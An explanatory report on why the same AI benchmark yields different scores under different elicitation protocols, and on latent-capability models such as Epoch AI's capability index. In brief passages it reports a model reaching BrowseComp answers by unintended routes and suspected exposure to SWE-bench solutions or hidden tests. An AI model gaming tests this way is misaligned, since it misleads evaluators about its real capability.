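# Comparing AI capability scores obtained under different elicitation protocols: shared latent capability and protocol-specific links

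## Why the same benchmark gives different scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish benchmark scores with almost every release, and outside organisations rerun many of the benchmarks. Buyers use the scores to rank models, forecasters use them to plot trends, and developers use them to help judge whether a model has become dangerously capable. All of these uses assume that scores on the same benchmark are comparable.

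The same model often gets different scores on the same benchmark because the score also depends on how the model was tested. The model is a trained network, a very large file of numbers that turns input text into output text. To get a score, somebody has to write instructions, decide how many tries the model gets, connect it to tools, pay for a certain amount of computation and mark the result. The *elicitation protocol* is everything that goes into a score apart from the model and the questions. For long tasks, the part of the protocol that matters most is the *scaffold*, the program around the model that gives it tools, prompts, memory and retries. Developers also call it a harness.

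Most readers of a benchmark score want to know how capable the model is, which nobody can observe directly. Statisticians who work on tests treat this as a *latent capability*, an unobserved number θ_m for each model m, inferred from its pattern of scores. Developers publish a score y, which depends on the model m, the benchmark b and the protocol p. A results table with one row per model and one column per benchmark leaves out p, so differences between rows may reflect different protocols as well as different models. When its updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood at 49% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic acknowledged that the benchmark measures a whole agent and that other teams had greatly improved results with the same model by working on the scaffold.

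Much of the evidence on the size of these effects comes from two benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on a real issue report from an open-source Python project. The model must change the project's code so that it passes tests the model cannot see.

Some differences between scores are due to chance. A score s on n questions has a standard error of roughly √(s(1−s)/n), or 3.0 percentage points for 77% on GPQA-Diamond and 1.9 points for 75% on SWE-bench Verified. The formula covers chance variation in both the choice of questions and the model's answers. Two protocols tested on the same questions share the variation from question choice, so the formula overstates the noise in that comparison. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the variation from the model's answers.

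### The parts of a protocol

Evaluators sometimes leave out tasks their machines cannot run, such as those in SWE-bench Verified that need network access or old software that will not install. Epoch AI, an independent benchmarking organisation, notes in *Why benchmarking is hard* that OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models. Suppose a developer reports 75% on 477 tasks, or 357.75 solved on average over several runs. If the model would have failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full set is 357.75/500, or 71.6%. If it would have solved them all, the score is 380.75/500, or 76.2%. The width of this range, 4.6 points, equals the share of tasks left out, whatever the reported score.

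Leads between rival models are often smaller than that. In August 2025, Anthropic's release announcement *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) reported a score of 74.5% for that model on all 500 tasks, and two days later OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 on 477. To keep its lead on the full set, GPT-5 would have had to solve more than 15 of the 23 omitted tasks. It may well have done so, since evaluators drop tasks because of software trouble, not difficulty. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks in its own runs, and its *SWE-bench Verified* estimates that omitting them would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. The omission could in principle shift a score by up to 3.2 points, but models on that leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16 at least once.

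The wording of the instructions varies even for a simple test. Epoch AI compared four evaluation programs that pose the GPQA-Diamond questions. Some tell the model to think step by step, and some prescribe an exact form for the last line of the answer. Their default temperatures, which control how much chance enters the choice of each next word, range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss under different prompts and temperatures, its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions, that spread is not statistically significant, and reruns of a single unchanged set-up varied about as much.

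On longer tasks, a prompt can also change how the model approaches the work. In the system card released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic reports adding instructions to its SWE-bench prompt for the model to use tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times, and to write its own tests first. The score went from 80.84% to 81.4%, a gain of about three tasks in 500.

Earlier models were far more sensitive to such details. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recall in *Every Eval Ever* that LLaMA 65B, a Meta model from 2023, scored either 63.7 or 48.8 on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects. The score depended on the evaluation harness, the software that formats the questions, runs the model and marks the answers. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance explains perhaps one point of the 14.9-point gap. The same group reran three models on fourteen older benchmarks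 and compared the results with the official records item by item. On one benchmark, WikiFact, about 92% of the item scores agreed, and random sampling is enough to explain the rest. On another, the comparison failed because a change of row order in the data-processing software had led the same procedure to pick different test examples.

The number of attempts changes what a score measures. "Pass@1" is the share of tasks a model solves on the first try, while "pass@8" is the share it solves at least once in eight tries. A model with a 30% chance of solving each task on any given try scores 30% on pass@1 and, if its attempts are independent, 94% on pass@8 (1 − 0.7⁸). Averaging the results of eight tries leaves the expected score at 30% but makes the estimate more precise. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3 Deep Think reports pass@8 on a physics benchmark and an average of eight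 runs on chemistry olympiad problems.

Developers also let a model make many attempts and then choose one answer by vote or by ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 63.7% of a 489-task subset of SWE-bench Verified in the ordinary way and 70.3% with parallel attempts and a ranking step, according to Anthropic figures repeated in Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, a news item on that model's release, lists three GPQA-Diamond scores: 84.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with parallel thinking, 84.6% for xAI's Grok 3 beta by majority vote over 64 tries, and 79.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort. If voting or parallel search adds about as much on GPQA-Diamond as the 6.6 points gained on SWE-bench Verified, the difference in protocol could explain all of o3-mini's 5-point deficit.

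Epoch AI found that, of the choices an evaluator makes, the scaffold has the largest effect on scores. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI's open-weight model, by up to 15. Differences that large are well outside sampling noise on 500 tasks, but they are the largest of several comparisons, so the typical difference is smaller.

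Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card has a similar case on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Anthropic ran GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, and got 57.5% with a neutral scaffold called Terminus-2 and 64.7% with OpenAI's own Codex CLI. The 7.2-point gap is probably real, because random variation between runs would give it a standard error of at most 3.3 points even if the 890 trials mentioned in the card were split between the two scaffolds. Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% with Terminus-2, so it leads the OpenAI model by 7.9 points on a common scaffold and by 0.7 points when each model uses the scaffold Anthropic found best for it. Anthropic's summary table has the smaller gap. Both comparisons are legitimate, one of models under equal conditions and the other of products. But when a leaderboard pairs each model with a different scaffold, readers can't separate the model's effect on the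 score from the scaffold's.

Current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can set how much of it they do. Opus 4.6 scored 55.1% on Terminal-Bench at low effort, 61.1% at medium and 65.4% at maximum. Low effort used 40% fewer output tokens, the word fragments that models write and that developers count to measure computation. The top score comes from 1,335 trials, so the 10-point difference between low and maximum is far too large to be due to chance. More effort does not always raise the score, however. On MCP-Atlas, another benchmark in the same card, the model scored 62.7% at high effort and 59.5% at maximum. Anthropic reported the lower score in its main table because it had used maximum effort elsewhere.

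The machines used for testing can also affect scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran one Claude model with one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and changed only how strictly the system enforced each task's memory and processor limits. The strictest of the six settings killed a run as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended allocation, while the loosest had no cap. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% at the strictest setting to 2.1% at three times the recommended allocation and 0.5% with no cap.

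Success rates, by contrast, stayed within noise up to three times the allocation (p = 0.40), because most of the runs that the system killed were likely to fail anyway. Beyond that, success rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6. More than half of the gain must therefore have come from runs that used the extra memory to solve tasks in ways the tighter limits ruled out, for instance by installing large software libraries. The total difference between the tightest and loosest limits was 6 points (p < 0.01). On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, raising the allocation to five times the baseline added 1.54 points, though Anthropic gives no significance test for that figure. It advises distrusting leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched.

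When evaluators use a model over the internet, its score can also depend on who hosts it. Many companies host the same open-weight models, and Epoch AI found that GPQA-Diamond scores varied by host for every model it tried. Some hosts cut answers short or refused requests at busy times. One never received the instruction on how hard gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed similarly at all three levels. Epoch AI counted such errors as wrong answers in this experiment, though not in its published scores, so the results overstate the differences a careful evaluator would see between hosts. The connection format can also matter. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and the common standard.

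Finally, scores depend on how the answers are marked. A short program can find the chosen letter in a multiple-choice answer, and SWE-bench runs its hidden tests, but other benchmarks use a second language model as judge. Stricter marking had a small effect in one case Anthropic measured. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, an improved check for cheating on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, exposed nine more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. Its score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%. Changing the formula can have a much larger effect. Batzner and colleagues computed Llama-2-7B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, and from identical predictions got 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, both of which published papers call perplexity.

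Faulty tests affect everyone who uses the benchmark, unlike a change of judge, so they don't necessarily make two scores differ. But they do change what a high score means. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 had not solved reliably in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

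### How developers ran SWE-bench Verified

Anthropic has changed its protocol for this benchmark with nearly every release. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, it ran 489 tasks and gave the model a command line, a file editor and a "planning tool". For the Claude 4 family it ran all 500 tasks, dropped the planning tool and reported scores without extended thinking, its term for long written-out reasoning. According to the Opus 4.1 announcement, which describes these changes, OpenAI's scores come from 477 tasks. For Opus 4.5 Anthropic averaged five trials, apparently still without extended thinking. For Opus 4.6 it turned on reasoning at maximum effort and averaged 25 trials. For Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 it kept the maximum effort but returned to averaging five trials.

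These changes matter when comparing scores across successive models. The Opus 4.6 card lists SWE-bench scores of 80.8% for the new model and 80.9% for its predecessor, which suggests no progress. If the older model was in fact run without extended thinking, the newer one needed a more generous protocol to reach about the same score, which a reader could take as evidence of a slight decline in coding. However, Opus 4.6 led by 5.6 points on Terminal-Bench. The two SWE-bench scores are not enough to tell whether coding ability improved, declined, or stayed the same.

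OpenAI was more consistent, using the 477-task subset from o3-mini onwards, so its scores are easier to compare with one another than with Anthropic's. For o3-mini, it averaged four single-attempt trials. Google gave few details for Gemini 2.5 but later began publishing separate methodology documents. For Gemini 3, it averaged ten trials run through its public interface. The model had a command line, a file tool and a tool for submitting the answer, and Google seems to have run the full set of tasks.

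Independent evaluators also revise their protocols. In February 2026 Epoch AI overhauled its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. It gave the new protocol a version number, retested key models and removed the old results from its default chart. None of the three developers has done anything as thorough with its own earlier results.

In the same month, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified because of the faulty tests and because it found signs that models had seen solutions during training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same type, but the change did not bring a common protocol. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.5 Flash, dated May, reports Gemini scores on SWE-bench Pro as averages of five runs with an internal version of Antigravity, Google's own coding harness. For rival models, it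 uses the developers' published scores by default. Google did better on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by restricting all models to results with Terminus-2.

Reporting has become patchier still in the second half of 2026. Morph (2026), a vendor whose page tracks Claude scores, lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro. It also reports that Claude Opus 5 came out in July without a SWE-bench score, and that Anthropic published results on Frontier-Bench and CursorBench instead. A vendor's tracker is weaker evidence than a system card, but if the 95.0% is correct, Fable 5 passed at least 57 of the 82 tasks in which OpenAI's reviewers found serious faults, even if it solved every other task. Either many of those faults are easier to get around than the reviewers thought, or the model had some knowledge of the hidden tests.

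### How often the settings are public

A full record of each protocol would at least let readers see which scores to treat separately, but public records are seldom that complete. Every Eval Ever, the repository that Batzner and colleagues maintain, gathers results from leaderboards, papers and log files into one format. In May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results, originally in 31 formats, for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. If each original format is weighted equally, 23% of records include the temperature, 23% include the limit on output length and 27% include the platform that served the model. If each result is weighted equally instead, the platform is missing or marked unknown in 98% of results.

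*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking tool built on this repository, so its figures come from much the same data and are not an independent sample. The paper counts a result as minimally reproducible if its record includes the temperature and the output limit, plus the evaluation plan and its limits for tasks in which the model acts as an agent. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, 4,975 of 5,079 results (98%) fail this standard. Across all benchmarks, 96.5% fail. Among agentic benchmarks, where scaffolds and budgets matter most, no record has either the plan or its limits.

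The repository has results from both the developer and an outside party for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. Outside parties had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields and developers 0.0%. The developers' figure counts only what reached the repository in structured form, and a converter may miss the many settings that developers put in footnotes and appendices. The Opus 4.6 card, for example, states the number of trials, the effort level and the machine type, though it gives the temperature only as "default".

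Second measurements are also rare, with only one party reporting results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. For example, GPT-5's scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 range from 84.7% to 98.9%, depending on who reports them. Not all of these gaps come from differences in protocol. The most striking gap on MMLU-Pro, 20.9% against 61.8% for "Llama 3.2", may be between two different models, since Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes.

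A developer can avoid much of this by running the rival models itself, under the same protocol as its own. Few makers of open-weight models do. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports from 2020 to 2026 and found that the developers had rerun the rival models under one set-up in 8 of them. Two language models coded each report, a third settled their disagreements, and Türkoğlu checked every quotation they relied on against the text.

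## One capability number behind many benchmark scores

Few developers rerun rival models, so people who compare models mostly rely on scores that others produced, and those scores have large gaps. Developers stop running a benchmark once models get nearly everything right, and early models score close to zero on the hardest recent benchmarks, so many pairs of models have no informative benchmark in common. Exam boards have a similar problem when pupils take different exams. One solution is *item response theory*, a statistical method that estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from the same table of answers.

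*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) applied this idea to AI models, treating each benchmark like a single exam question. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind wrote it, and Google DeepMind funded the study. The paper's equation is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one number. Epoch AI updates the index as new scores come in.

### The Rosetta Stone equation

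The equation predicts the score of model m on benchmark b:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's latent capability (the same quantity as θ_m), and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Ho and colleagues chose this curve as a smooth version of a simpler relationship, in which accuracy rises linearly with capability except where the benchmark is too easy or too hard to tell models apart.

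The slope α_b describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. It is steep when the tasks are about equally hard and shallow when their difficulty varies widely. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty on the current index, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index would go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

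The equation is easier to work with after a change of scale. The *logit* of a score is the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate, and it undoes the S-curve:

logit(score) = α_b·C_m − α_b·D_b

On this scale each benchmark is a straight line, with slope α_b and intercept −α_b·D_b.

The equation can compare models that share no benchmark. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 1, and a bridging model took both, scoring 50% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. The logits of these scores are 0 and about −2, so the hard benchmark is about 2 units more difficult. Model A took only the easy benchmark and scored 88%, while Model B took only the hard one and scored 50%. Each score puts the model about 2 units above the bridging model, so the equation rates A and B as equally capable. If the slopes are also unknown, the fit needs at least two bridging models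 of different capability.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, since those do little to link one benchmark to another. They estimated 255 unknowns, consisting of a capability for each model and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. They used least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values to keep estimates based on few scores from becoming extreme.

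No amount of data can determine the scale's origin or unit, so both have to be chosen by convention. If you add 5 to every capability and every difficulty, the differences C_m − D_b stay the same, and so do all the predicted scores. The predictions also stay the same if you double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the origin and unit by giving WinoGrande, an older test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

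On that scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at high effort has 2.65. Calling GPT-5 1.7 times as capable would be meaningless, because the ratio depends on using WinoGrande as the zero point. Comparisons between gaps don't depend on the choice of zero or unit, so OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16 on this scale, remains about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5 if either changes.

Predicted and actual scores agree fairly well. The average R², the share of variation in scores that the equation accounts for, is 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The equation was fitted to these same scores, so the R² values measure how well one capability number describes the data, not how well it would predict new results.

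### The Bayesian index

Epoch AI fitted its index by least squares until November 2026, when it switched to a Bayesian method. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that one reason for the change was to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty. A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values for each unknown, and uses the data to narrow it. Epoch AI publishes the average and a 90% interval of the resulting distribution for each model's capability.

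The S-curve is unchanged, but the new version also describes how actual scores scatter around the expected score, μ. It uses a beta distribution, which only allows values between 0 and 1. The standard deviation of the scatter is 2·s_b·√(μ(1−μ)), where s_b is the noise level of benchmark b. With s_b at 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50% and 4.4 points at 95%. The full distribution is Beta(μν, (1−μ)ν), where ν = (1 − 4s_b²)/(4s_b²).

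| Unknown | Prior | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Capability C_m | Uniform from −50 to 50 | None |
| Difficulty D_b | Uniform from −50 to 50 | Difficulties add up to 0, which fixes the origin |
| Slope α_b | Lognormal with median 1, its spread learned from the data | Slopes have a geometric mean of 1, which fixes the unit |
| Noise level s_b | Lognormal, its median and spread learned from the data | Between 0 and 0.5 |

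After the fit, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because these two scores are fixed, they have no uncertainty, and the intervals for all other models give the uncertainty in their positions relative to these two. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record at 174. That puts it further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

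To enter the index, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment that puts benchmarks on a common range. A model that qualifies keeps its other scores too, including perfect ones. A beta distribution cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI replaces these scores with 0.001 and 0.999. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that the index depends on this choice. The formula for the beta distribution contains the logarithm of one minus the score, which changes as much between 0.999 and 0.9999 as between 0.9 and 0.99, so an arbitrary choice of decimal place can have the same effect as a real difference in performance.

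### Where protocol differences end up

Neither version of the equation has a term for the elicitation protocol, and the only inputs are a model, a benchmark and a score. Ho and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the set-up matters. Their data combine Epoch AI's own runs, which use consistent set-ups, with outside results that generally use different scaffolds for different models on the same benchmark. Any protocol effects therefore have to show up in the equation's other terms.

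If one developer uses a generous protocol on every benchmark, its models' estimated capabilities rise. If every developer uses a generous protocol on one benchmark, that benchmark's estimated difficulty falls. Irregular differences in protocol add noise. When stronger models get more generous protocols, the benchmark's estimated slope becomes too steep, because the protocols widen the score gap between strong and weak models.

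A protocol change causes a larger error in the index when it affects more of a model's scores. GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified moved by up to 11 percentage points when Epoch AI changed the scaffold. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a rise from 60% to 71% corresponds to 4.9 points on the index. If a model has eight equally informative scores and the scaffold raises only one of them by this much, its index rises by roughly 0.6. If a better protocol raises all eight by the same amount on the logit scale, the index rises by the full 4.9, and the cause can't be identified from the pattern of scores.

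The protocol used to test one model can also change another model's rating. In the example with two benchmarks, suppose B had a better scaffold than the bridging model, and that with B's scaffold the bridging model would have scored 27% on the hard benchmark instead of 12%. With that score, the hard benchmark would be only 1 unit more difficult than the easy one, and B would be rated 1 unit below A. The original tie came from testing the bridging model with a weaker scaffold, even though nobody made a mistake in testing A or B.

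Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may publish only their most flattering results, and notes that the index also includes Epoch AI's own runs and results from independent leaderboards. These additional sources reduce the influence of selective reporting, but some of a model's scores can still come from its own developer. Separate intercepts and slopes for each protocol would at least represent the differences between protocols in the equation.

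### How many dimensions the scores have

Both versions also assume that one number per model is enough. A single index is useful only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which they do. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

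*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports the cleanest test so far. One operator, Artificial Analysis, ran every model with the same harness, so differences between developers' scaffolds cannot have produced the pattern. Zhu applied principal component analysis to 96 configurations, each a model at one effort setting, with scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first component, which is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across configurations, accounted for 79.4% of the total variation. Only this component was larger than chance would produce, which Zhu estimated from random data of the same shape.

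A prediction test, however, favored using more than one number. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, concentrating on four benchmarks that imitate paid work. A simple average of the other scores predicted 77% of the variation, while a version with three factors predicted 81%, a statistically reliable improvement. The improvement also appeared on the other eight benchmarks, but it reversed when Zhu used decision-tree methods, which fitted the data worse overall. One number therefore captures most of the differences between these models, but probably misses some systematic ones.

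The first component is weaker in Epoch AI's own, more varied collection of scores, where *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that it explains about half of the variation. The collection includes vision benchmarks, which Zhu's main analysis leaves out, and scores from many different protocols. It also has gaps, which Epoch AI filled with estimates based on similar models. Any of these could account for the lower share.

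The second component in that analysis is only borderline significant, but its weights follow a recognisable pattern. They are positive for benchmarks on which models operate computers or do office work, and negative for video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, while the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

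Epoch AI now measures such differences more directly, using a method described in its *Domain-specific ECI*. The method keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from the benchmarks in one field. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as expected for a model with a general index of 160. The method cannot show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at programming, because Epoch AI rescales each field's index to match the general one.

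Claude models generally scored higher on the software index than on the general index, and lower on the mathematics index, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). The software advantage held across most generations, but the mathematics gap had shrunk to less than a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Specialisation can reverse the ranking of two models. Epoch AI's staff page *Alexander Barry* lists results from September 2026, before the switch to the Bayesian method. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on the software index. A buyer choosing a programming assistant by the general index alone would have picked the model with the lower software score.

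### Capability or model size?

Even a dominant first component may measure something other than general capability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the capabilities in ordinary latent-factor models are often proxies for model size. Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so size alone can make scores on unrelated benchmarks correlate. No comparable design choice drives so much of the variation among human test-takers.

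Kearns's alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, includes model size as a variable. Size helps predict a model's capabilities, the capabilities predict its benchmark scores, and each score also has its own measurement error. Kearns fitted this model to results from a public leaderboard of open-weight models. It fitted better than ordinary latent factors on measures that account for both simplicity and closeness to the data. It also predicted benchmarks outside the fitted set better than a rival method that extracts capabilities using principal components and ignores measurement error. The dominant factor that had seemed to represent size disappeared. In Zhu's account of the same work, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

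A correlation of 0.48 is still substantial, so size does not explain everything the tests share. The first component can also be linked to size without being spurious. If larger models are better at most tasks, a good measure of general capability should rise with size, just as a good measure of children's strength rises with age. Kearns's result weakens the idea that a factor identifies a distinct skill more than the idea that it ranks models by overall performance.

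Developers rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date explained about half the variance in the dominant factor (R² of about 0.5). Adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of the variation the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with only 96 configurations, the uncertainty interval for the drop includes zero. In collections of developers' own scores, part of an apparent trend in capability could also come from changes in testing protocols over time, such as Anthropic's changes on SWE-bench.

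### Real attribute or summary of scores

These findings are consistent with two views of what the index measures. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes it as an attempt to capture "a broad, underlying capability", much as an IQ test does. On this view, a model has a general ability that causes it to do well or badly on many tasks. On the other view, the index only summarises scores that happen to move together, as a price index summarises many prices without a separate "price level" behind them.

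The best argument that the capability number measures a real attribute is that it predicts results not used to estimate it. Ho and colleagues compared capability with time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models with known horizons and tested it on the rest. Capability predicted the logarithm of the horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. If the number only restated the benchmark scores, it would not be obvious why it predicts another measure so well. However, time horizons come largely from software tasks, so they resemble some of the benchmarks.

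But the same success could come from the way developers work. Epoch AI's article on Claudiness contrasts a "deep" world, where a single ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" one, where developers have to improve each ability separately and do so because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. The article takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on programming did not automatically produce exceptional mathematics. A better test would use an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for. If models with a high index did well on it, that would favour a deep ability. However, outsiders do not know what the models saw in training.

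*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* separately argues that the apparent gaps between models depend on the S-curve, which Epoch AI adopted by convention. Other curves can fit the scores equally well. With the logistic curve, going from 99% to 99.9% takes 1.16 times the capability gain of going from 50% to 88%. With the cumulative normal curve, which statisticians also use for this purpose, it takes 0.65 times as much. The two curves barely differ in the middle of the range, so this matters most for benchmarks that models have nearly solved.

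The essay also argues that the choice of benchmarks can bias the index. If Epoch AI adds many difficult programming benchmarks, a model that is strong at programming will rise on the "general" index. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and many of them test the reasoning, mathematics and programming that newer models specialise in. The change in tests could therefore explain part of the index's acceleration in 2024. The order of models is more reliable than the gaps between them, since the models' ranks correlate at about 0.97 with their index values.

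The evidence supports using one number to rank models that differ widely and to predict missing scores, but it does not establish that a single cause lies behind that number. If the number measures a real general ability, it would be the same whichever benchmarks were used, so a protocol correction worked out on programming tasks could use the same capability values as one for mathematics. If it only summarises the chosen scores, its values depend on which benchmarks are chosen, and a correction based on them may too.

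### Why specialisation can look like a protocol effect

A score above the level the index predicts can come from the developer's specialisation or from its protocol. Suppose the index predicts that a new model will score 60% on a programming benchmark, and its developer reports 68%. The developer may have trained the model especially hard on programming, or it may have built a scaffold that would add 8 points to any model's score. If that developer's models always run in its scaffold, and no other models do, the scores on this benchmark fit both explanations equally well.

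The observed gaps are small enough that either explanation could account for them. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse, and that the pattern reversed on GeoBench, a test that uses images. They treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimised more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images. In September 2026, Fable 5.1's software index was 3 points above its general index. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that difference raises an expected score from 50% to 57%. This 7-point increase is smaller than the 11-point difference that a change of scaffold made to GPT-5's score. An index for one field can be based on only two benchmarks, so a single favourable scaffold can strongly affect it.

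A good programming scaffold can make a model look weak in other fields. The boosted programming score raises the model's estimated general capability a little, which raises the predicted scores in every field. Unchanged mathematics scores then fall below the new prediction. This false deficit is small when one score out of eight is boosted, but it grows with the share of programming benchmarks in the collection.

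Still, protocols probably do not explain all of Claude's profile. Its advantage in software lasted through most generations, although Anthropic kept changing how it ran SWE-bench. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.2-Codex by more when both used the neutral scaffold Terminus-2 than when each used its best scaffold, so Anthropic's own scaffold cannot explain that lead. But OpenAI may have trained its model to work in Codex CLI, which would put it at a disadvantage in the neutral scaffold. In that case the model is partly specialised in a protocol, and even a perfectly matched test would not separate that from its specialisation in software.

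Other tests can distinguish the simpler cases. If a developer's scaffold caused the high score, rival models should also improve when they use it. If special training caused it, the advantage should remain when an outside evaluator runs all the models in several scaffolds that none of their developers built. Both tests require scores for the same model under more than one protocol, so they can't be done with a table that has only one score per model and benchmark.

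## Linear and relaxed-linear links from capability to a reported score

Once some models have scores under more than one protocol, the equation can include the protocol. A *link* is the equation that turns a model's latent capability into its expected score on one benchmark under one protocol. The simplest link is a straight line:

g(y) = κ_bp + λ_bp·θ_m + error

As before, y is the reported score and θ_m is the model's capability. The function g, usually the logit, transforms the score so that its relation to capability is linear. The intercept κ_bp is the expected value of g(y) for a model with capability 0, so it is higher for an easy benchmark or a generous protocol. The slope λ_bp is the rise in g(y) for each unit of capability. The error term covers chance and any other variation the line doesn't explain.

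### How much of the line depends on the protocol

The Epoch index leaves p out. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses the same kind of line, on the logit scale, to estimate how fast AI prices have fallen for a given level of quality. The data contain 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks, and 357 pairs of model and benchmark have several published scores, 3.3 on average. The equation predicts the same value for all the scores in a pair, so any difference between them counts as error. Zhu enters each score as a separate observation, so a benchmark with three published scores for a model has three times the usual influence on that model's estimated capability. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.449 logits, and an error of that size would turn an expected 50% into 61%. Protocol differences probably account for some of the error.

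Ho and colleagues kept only the highest score when a model had several from different settings, and left out SWE-bench results from specialised scaffolds. Taking the maximum makes test conditions more alike by moving each model towards its most favourable protocol, but it also tends to give higher scores to models tested more often. If two settings are equally good and each score has independent noise of 2 percentage points, the higher of the two is on average 1.1 points too high.

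Each protocol can instead have its own intercept, while the benchmark keeps a single slope. Switching protocols then moves every model by the same amount on the logit scale. A shift of 0.5 multiplies the odds of success by 1.65. The gain in percentage points depends on the starting score. The same shift raises a score of 50% to 62.2% but a score of 95% only to 96.9%, so a constant effect on the logit scale looks smaller for high-scoring models in a results table.

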